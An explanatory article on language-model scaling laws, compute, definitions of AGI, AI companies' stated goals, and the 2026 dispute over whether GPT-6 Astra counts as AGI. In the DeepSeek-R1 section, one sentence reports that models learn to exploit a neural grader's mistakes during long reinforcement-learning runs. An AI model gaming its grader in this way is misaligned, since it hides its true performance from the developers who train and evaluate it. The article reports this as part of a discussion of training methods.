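# Artificial general intelligence as the goal of language-model development, and whether hardware limits will bring new methods

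## Language models, computing power and scaling laws

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and act. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Several of the companies behind them say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though companies define it differently. For most of the past decade, developers improved models mainly through larger training runs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. This has led to a long-running dispute over whether more computing power is enough to reach AGI, and what would happen to research if chips, memory, electricity or money ran short.

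### From predicting text to reasoning

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This repeats over trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions.

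The loss in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. A loss of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4). That number of equally likely options is called the perplexity, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity".

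Developers then refine the base model in post-training. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from a program that checks the answers. Scoring by such programs made the current "reasoning" models possible.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek described the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each maths or coding question, the model writes 16 answers. A program compares each final result with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives the answer a reward. A second reward depends only on whether the answer keeps to the required format. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers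 are right, and the format reward is ignored, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, within limits on how far one step may move the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs problems that the model can solve some of the time.

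DeepSeek ran this training for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew longer, up to thousands of tokens, with more checking and second attempts, although no one had shown the model examples of such reasoning. However, the model mixed English and Chinese within a single answer and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as graders because models learn to exploit a grader's mistakes over long training runs. The technique is most reliable where a simple rule can determine whether an answer is correct, and much of the later disagreement about AGI concerns work where no such rule exists.

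Using more inference compute, the computation a trained model performs when it answers, can also improve performance. When DeepSeek took the most common answer among 16 attempts instead of a single attempt, the same model's AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. OpenAI had reported the general pattern in September 2024, when *Learning to reason with LLMs* showed that o1, the company's first reasoning model, performed better both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before each answer. Developers pay for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

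### Counting compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes 2, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4. The rule ignores some operations that increase in number with the length of the text, but its estimates are still close to the full count. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations individually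 for six model sizes, and each total was within 10% of the rule's estimate.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the rule gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost 19 years to train it, and a thousand such machines would need about a week. To write each token of an answer, the same model needs only the first 2 FLOP per parameter, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning therefore takes ten thousand times as much computation as a one-token reply, which is why inference now competes with training for the same chips.

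### The laws of 2020 and 2022

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. The relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that the main practical use of scaling laws is to decide how to split a compute budget between a bigger model and more data.

Kaplan's group, most of it at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as data did not run short. Details such as the network's depth or width mattered little by comparison. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening at the top of their range, though they noted that it must eventually, since loss cannot fall below zero. Based on the fit, they recommended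 putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should grow about 5.5-fold and the data only 1.8-fold. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, followed that pattern.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this recommendation. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's group had advised growing models faster than data, which Hoffmann's team attributed partly to the learning rate, the setting that controls how large each adjustment to the model is. Kaplan's group had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, regardless of the amount of data. Partway through such a schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be after a schedule of the right length, so the group underestimated what a model can achieve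 with less data. To test their rule, Hoffmann's team trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as an existing DeepMind model, Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on over four times the data. It correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, a broad academic exam, against 60.0% for Gopher. For one of the team's three fitting methods, this was a large extrapolation, because the method used only runs of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much.

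The Chinchilla formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If compute increases tenfold and the increase is split evenly, so that N and D each grow by the square root of ten, the two penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118 and the loss to about 1.86.

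Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot, refitted the curve and obtained different constants. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the published exponents had introduced a further bias. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the original team had made fewer than 500. The original constants imply a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The refitted constants imply about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the sizes of the original models were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the 20-to-1 ratio barely changes whichever sizes are used. Researchers still disagree about how to fit such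 curves, for example in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

Here is the worked example under both sets of constants, carried one step further (the losses are arithmetic from the two formulas):

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
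| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

In both columns, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by a predictable but shrinking amount. With the published constants, the first tenfold increase reduces it by about 0.07 and the second by about 0.05, and halving the distance to the floor E takes a hundredfold increase. The floor is 1.69 in one column and 1.82 in the other, so the room left for improvement also differs. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor on the first fit and 0.16 above it on the second.

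Developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 ratio closely. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a reported 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, so departing from it does not refute the law. A company that expects to serve millions of users has good reason to train a smaller model on more data than the ratio recommends, because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

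Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved as compute increases. The share rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling estimated from the fit. Some levelling is inevitable because no model can solve more than 100% of a problem set, but a ceiling below 100% would mean that more compute with the same training recipe could not solve the remaining problems. Forecasts also extend less far than in pretraining. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), extrapolation works well in mathematics up to about twice the compute of the fitted runs, and less dependably in coding and planning.

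### What a falling loss leaves open

None of these formulas predicts what a model will be able to do. A drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 means that the model predicts text somewhat better, but it doesn't show whether the model can now prove a theorem or run a project. Models have gained wider abilities as their predictions have improved, but people have mostly learned which ability appears at which loss by training models and testing them.

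OpenAI supplied the best recent illustration in November 2026, when it published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 on one fixed set of text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. The newest models are below 0.8, and he links that level to major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He also stresses that no one could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values. (The text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the figures do not compare with the 1.94 above.)

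Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, calculate that the loss in this series fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cautions that changes in how the models divide text into tokens may distort the results, and that the test set is small. More important for the dispute about scaling, the series plots loss against release date rather than compute, so it cannot by itself distinguish the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

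### Better methods, measured in compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs 3 × 10²³ FLOP to reach a given performance and the new one needs 10²³, the compute-equivalent gain is 3.

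That factor need not be constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute, and one of its examples is the switch from Kaplan's recommendation to Chinchilla's. The two recipes perform about equally well at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, but the gain from switching grows at larger scales. A laboratory with few chips would measure almost no benefit from a scale-dependent method like this and might reasonably discard it.

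The definition also doesn't settle what counts as a method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) credit better training data with a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 and better model recipes with a 3.7-fold gain, both in small experiments. Whether this history favors scale or new ideas depends on which of the two includes better data.

### Three senses of "scaling alone"

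Much of the public quarrel over whether "scaling alone" will lead to AGI is between people who are making different claims.

In its narrowest sense, the phrase means pretraining a larger network of the same type on more text, with no other changes. The Chinchilla formula describes only this version, and few developers now limit themselves to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use. Showing that pretraining alone falls short of AGI would therefore be weak evidence about the methods companies now use.

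A broader sense of scaling covers more compute across pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, using today's methods. In this sense the claim is substantial and could turn out false, for example if reinforcement learning kept reaching ceilings below human performance, or if skill on checkable tasks did not carry over to the rest of cognitive work.

In its broadest sense, the phrase means continuing the present research programme with its ordinary improvements, such as better data, more efficient networks and new training environments. Most people who expect AGI from the current path probably mean this. It is also the hardest version to test, because it is unclear which improvements count as ordinary. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks now looks routine, but a sceptic in 2022 could fairly have called it the missing idea. Anyone who uses the phrase in this sense should give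 an example of an advance that would not count.

The views differ on whether lower loss and more reinforcement learning will produce every ability that AGI requires, or whether some abilities, such as lasting learning from experience after training, need a different kind of system. Past progress is relevant to that question, so it matters how much of it came from compute and how much from methods that would have worked without the extra chips. The views also differ on how soon and how tightly chips, memory, power or money will limit development, and on how scarcity would affect research if it came. It might direct researchers towards methods that use less compute, which economists call induced innovation. It might equally slow them down, because testing a new method also takes compute, and the benefits of a scale-dependent method appear only in large runs.

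## AGI as the declared goal of AI companies

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI intends to build such systems, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build them. The Next Web, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), described the company as "all-in on AGI". Most of OpenAI's rivals have since announced a similar aim, often under another name and with a different standard for success.

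### The companies' own words

OpenAI's wording has varied. Within days of the Charter's release, Jack Clark (2018), then the company's strategy and communications director, told a US congressional hearing that the goal was for "powerful artificial intelligence" to benefit humanity. By 2024, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or economic value.

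In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), still repeats the company's mission sentence, but he also describes the goal as putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, and he warns against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the document as a shift in focus from future AGI to present-day politics.

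In June 2026, as OpenAI prepared for a possible stock-market listing, it published a plan with three goals. *OpenAIが上場準備へ「すべての人にAGIを」* (Raymond, 2026), an article for the Japanese outlet ASCII, lists them as an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. The Charter had described a threshold for the whole economy, whereas a personal AGI is closer to a product that a company can sell to individual customers. Altman's latest public description includes no threshold. He told a conference in December that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

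Google (2025) defines AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and said in April 2025 that it could arrive within the coming years. This bar is lower than the Charter's in one respect, since a system only has to match people, but it also covers cognitive tasks that nobody pays for. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes human-level AGI as a goal of many of the largest AI organisations and examines how AI might develop beyond it, towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). According to Minute Mirror's *After AGI, What Comes Next?*, AGI in that paper's framework means performing most cognitive tasks at roughly the level of an average person.

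Chinese developers also describe AGI as their goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and that reaching it with limited resources meant studying new model structures. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025. By September he was describing AGI as a first step and superintelligence as the ultimate aim.

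Two American companies have made superintelligence their stated goal. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, announced in June 2024 that its only goal and only product was a safe superintelligence. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described his vision of "personal superintelligence" for everyone. But Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. Wang also accused the industry of lazy thinking for treating superintelligence as inevitable.

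Anthropic, the developer of Claude, avoids both terms in its best-known statement of the aim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that he disliked the term AGI and preferred "powerful AI". He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it gave its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. "Advanced AI" has no defined endpoint, so nobody could say when Anthropic had achieved it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the 318-page prospectus.

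Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" doesn't settle the meaning either. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind use the term for a system more capable than large organisations of people. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind is hiring a post-AGI research scientist* uses the more common definition, an AI smarter than the smartest human in all domains. A system could be much smarter than any human in every domain and still be worse than a large pharmaceutical company at developing a drug.

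### What each definition would count as success

Apart from the companies' mission statements, researchers have tried to define AGI in measurable terms. Their definitions differ in what they measure and which people the machine has to match.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid for classifying AI systems in *Levels of AGI* (2023). The grid separates the breadth of a system's abilities from its level of performance, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A general system is "emerging" if it equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person, "competent" if it reaches the median of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging. They excluded physical work but included the ability to learn new skills, and they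 judged a system by the tasks it could do, whether or not anyone used it for them.

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the first of them, that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy skill at any fixed task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, the score on a task is

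difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

weighted by the skill reached and averaged over the tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a game to the same standard, one in 10 hours of play and the other in 10,000, the first is far more intelligent on this measure. There is no natural point on the scale at which AGI begins, so human efficiency has to serve as the reference.

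*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues based their measure on psychometrics, the science of mental testing. They divided cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 about 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a model that did so would total only 90% even with perfect scores on the other nine abilities.

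| Definition | What it measures | Bar for success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work, done with high autonomy | Better than humans at most of it |
| Google | Cognitive tasks | At least as capable as humans at most of them |
| Morris and colleagues, "competent" level | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | The median skilled adult |
| Chollet | Efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks | No fixed point |
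| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult in all ten |
| Amodei, "powerful AI" | Most intellectual fields, with long autonomous work | A Nobel Prize winner |

A system might do most office jobs better than the people who hold them, but retain nothing from one week to the next unless its developer retrains it. If office work made up enough of the economy, this system would be AGI under the Charter's definition but not under that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Its rating on Chollet's measure would depend on how much training data each job had taken. Another system might pick up any new game or tool as quickly as a bright child but know no law, medicine or accounting. Chollet's measure would rate it very highly, though it would be nowhere near AGI under the Charter's definition.

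The choice also affects the dispute over scaling. If success means outperforming people at most paid work, heavy training on one occupation after another might be enough, and more compute would allow more of that training. But if success requires lasting memory or learning as efficiently as a person, compute helps only to the extent that it produces those abilities. Someone who says that scaling alone will reach AGI and someone who denies it may be using different definitions from the table.

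### How the definition moves the date

Comparing forecasts is hard because different people answer different questions. The cleanest comparisons keep the forecaster fixed and change only the definition.

Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, gives a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028 and expects "full" AGI within a decade in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). Minimal AGI can do the cognitive things that people can typically do, while full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including its rarest achievements. Switching from the first definition to the second could alone add most of a decade to his forecast.

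The forecasting site Metaculus runs two long-standing questions about when general AI will arrive, each defined by a set of tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. For the "first general AI system", it must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and sound, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from its parts. In late July 2026 the site listed August 2028 for the weaker version and October 2032 for the stronger, with 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters on each. The model car probably accounts for some of the roughly four-year gap, since it brings in robotics, which Morris and colleagues deliberately excluded. Many parts of the weaker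 question test things that language models have done for years, so its date may depend partly on whether anyone runs the full set on one system.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, uses a much more demanding definition. In its survey of April and May 2026, AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of general prediction. These are different people from the Metaculus crowd, so the definition can't explain the whole gap of almost two decades. The word "every" must explain a good part of it, because a system that met the standard in all but a few occupations would not count, even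 though it would change the economy enormously.

All of these forecasts predate the events of September 2026, when several prominent people announced that AGI was already here.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, but suggested that people might look back on it as the model that did. However, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its written materials. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI a very poorly defined term and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times'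 *GPT-6 Astra*.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, went further and declared that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) points out that he offered neither a definition nor further evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that announcing AGI without defining it muddies the debate. He also argued that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions, because good results on some benchmarks and real progress in fields such as programming do not establish general ability.

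The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed from Turing's imitation game onwards. It found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had directly evaluated the model on others. Marcus himself had proposed one of the tests, a list of ten tasks drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Nearly everyone would fail some of these tasks, such as writing books of Pulitzer Prize quality, so a system could fail the test and still be AGI by Google's definition.

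The fairest standard for a claim by OpenAI's president is OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires high autonomy. Astra clearly improved in autonomy. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, it completed 72.6% of the work at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business workflows.

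The Charter also requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work, and none of these percentages shows that. Without skilled workers' scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether 41.4% is dismal or impressive. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below its own predecessor on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. This result counts more directly against the claim, because a model that had just become better than people at most paid work should not rank below its predecessor on the test closest to paid work. However, one benchmark is weak evidence either way.

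Supporters of the claim can point to ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a system learns unfamiliar game-like environments, so it is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels, but its score fell from 99.9% to 62.7% when it could not keep its reasoning between moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called this meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, because closed, rule-bound puzzles leave out much of what makes the real world difficult.

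It was also unclear which system people were judging. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society stresses that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Brockman's belief that OpenAI has reached AGI could therefore refer to the company's systems taken together, whereas most definitions of AGI refer to a single system.

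On this evidence, Astra did not meet the Charter's definition of AGI. It is less clear whether it met Google's looser definition, because there is no agreed list of what counts as "most cognitive tasks".

In November, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, often described as the most important open problem in mathematics, by guiding Claude through the argument. Giella wrote on 23 November that nobody had yet checked the work. Four days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described the proof as machine-verified. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Musk, who runs the company that develops the rival chatbot Grok, took the result to mean that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's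 chief AI scientist, replied that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while fully autonomous driving remains unsolved despite billions of hours of data.

Readers replied to LeCun that the teenager also had 17 years of experience before the first lesson, and that driverless taxis already carry paying customers. The first reply is a good one under Chollet's formula, which puts prior knowledge in the denominator, but it only narrows the gap, since 17 years is about 150,000 hours. Musk was judging a system by its best achievement, while LeCun was judging it by how easily it learns ordinary things. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis satisfies part of Amodei's description of powerful AI, which includes proving unsolved theorems. It is weaker evidence of autonomy. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies in the month's mathematical and scientific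 results.

### Whether the goal steers the work

A company could put AGI in its mission statement and still behave like any other software business. The mission would matter if it led the company to do things it would not do for revenue alone.

OpenAI's June plan puts an automated AI researcher first among its goals and suggests that by March 2028 AI could do a considerable share of the company's research alongside its staff. According to OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, this is because the company expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. OpenAI has begun to work this way. Other models played a significant part in supervising the training of Astra, which was a first for the company.

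Anthropic appears to have made the same bet. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve their successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Altman concedes that buying huge amounts of compute while revenue is relatively small looks weird, and explains it by a belief in future prosperity for everyone. Spending on that scale makes little sense unless a company expects its models to become much more useful.

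The signs at Google DeepMind are smaller. 404 Media found the laboratory advertising for a scientist to study what comes after AGI, and took the listing as a concrete step, or at least as a sign that the laboratory still believes in AGI. The listing is weak evidence, because one job costs the laboratory very little.

For several years the term AGI also had legal force in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest backer. The early agreements licensed only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profit. That figure measures commercial success and gives almost no information about what the systems can do.

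The companies revised the terms in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, but any models it built with OpenAI's intellectual property before AGI was declared had to stay under a compute limit. Willison (2026), a software developer who collected the successive wordings of the terms, shows that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

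On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but on 27 April they abandoned it. Under the new terms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft holds a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, regardless of technological progress. So when Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era in September, his statement did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Six months earlier, a formal claim to have reached AGI would have gone to the expert panel, and a great deal of money would have depended on its verdict.

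The end of the clause suggests that AGI was too vague a term for two large companies to base a contract on. It doesn't show that OpenAI stopped trying to build AGI.

There is also plenty of evidence that revenue steers the work. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reports that OpenAI had spread itself over video generation, shopping and other ventures before Anthropic overtook it on the success of a coding assistant, Claude Code. OpenAI shut down or delayed several initiatives and concentrated on its own coding agent, Codex. In March it reported revenue of $2 billion a month and credited growth in Codex and ChatGPT advertising. In Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, Altman describes the competition as a race to deliver the best technology and build the best business, and he seems to see no tension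 between the two.

For coding, commercial goals and AGI research may not conflict. Customers pay for an agent that writes software well, and such an agent is also most of what an automated AI researcher needs. OpenAI's turn towards Codex could equally be an attempt to win Anthropic's customers or to reach automated research sooner, so it doesn't favour either explanation. Advertising is easier to interpret because it contributes only money to the research.

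A conflict between the two aims would be a real test, for example if a line of research looked promising for AGI but had no product in sight for five years. A public company would find such research harder to defend. Raymond notes that a listing brings pressure from disclosure, market valuation and shareholders who expect growth, and OpenAI has said that some things are easier to do as a private company. Anthropic has protected itself more than most, because its share structure leaves public investors without a say and its founders largely in control. The founders describe the company as "deeply values-driven" in their prospectus letter, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The share structure lets them put the mission before profit but doesn't guarantee that they will.

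The abstract goal of AGI probably guides few week-to-week decisions. The goal of building an automated researcher guides many more, because a company can specify it, build towards it and notice when it is late. A laboratory with this goal will put its effort into coding, mathematics and experiments that a computer can run, where programs can check the results. It may leave robotics or lasting memory until later, in the hope that the automated researcher will solve them.

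### The case against AGI as a research goal

Some researchers think the field should give up the goal altogether. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made the fullest case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper that describes six traps. They argue that organising research around such a contested idea makes it harder to choose good goals, but they do not claim that AGI is impossible.

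They call one trap the illusion of consensus. Because everyone uses the same word, researchers, companies and the public believe that they agree on where the field is going when they do not. The Astra dispute fits this description. Huang and Brockman announced that AGI had arrived without defining it, and Marcus denied it using a standard they had not accepted. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Francesca Rossi, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, surveyed researchers and found that most doubted deep learning alone would reach AGI. She also says in Brodsky's *Beyond big models* that different people mean different things by the term.

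Another trap is that the goal "supercharges" bad science. Machine learning already has trouble with tests that do not measure what they are meant to measure, and a target with no agreed meaning makes that worse, since almost any impressive score can pass for progress towards it. Live Science, drawing on reporting by Fortune, gives an example from Astra's launch. OpenAI's draft materials listed 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page showed 99.9%. The company also changed the model's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the shifting figures to repeated testing under slightly different conditions in search of the best result. Careless reporting also happens when AGI is not the goal, so this example does not show that the goal caused the problem.

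Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to treating AGI as a purely technical goal, because every version of it contains a judgement about what matters. For example, the Charter's definition refers to "economically valuable work", which includes a trader's job but not a parent's unpaid care for a child. A company that optimises for this definition has taken a position on what intelligence is for, even if unintentionally.

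They use "goal lottery" to describe how a goal can win because of funding, publicity and luck, largely regardless of its scientific or social merit. The phrase adapts Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", her argument that research ideas often succeed because they happen to suit the available chips. If both arguments are right, the two effects reinforce each other. Investors fund the goal, companies spend the money on one kind of hardware, and methods that suit that hardware then look like the natural way to reach the goal.

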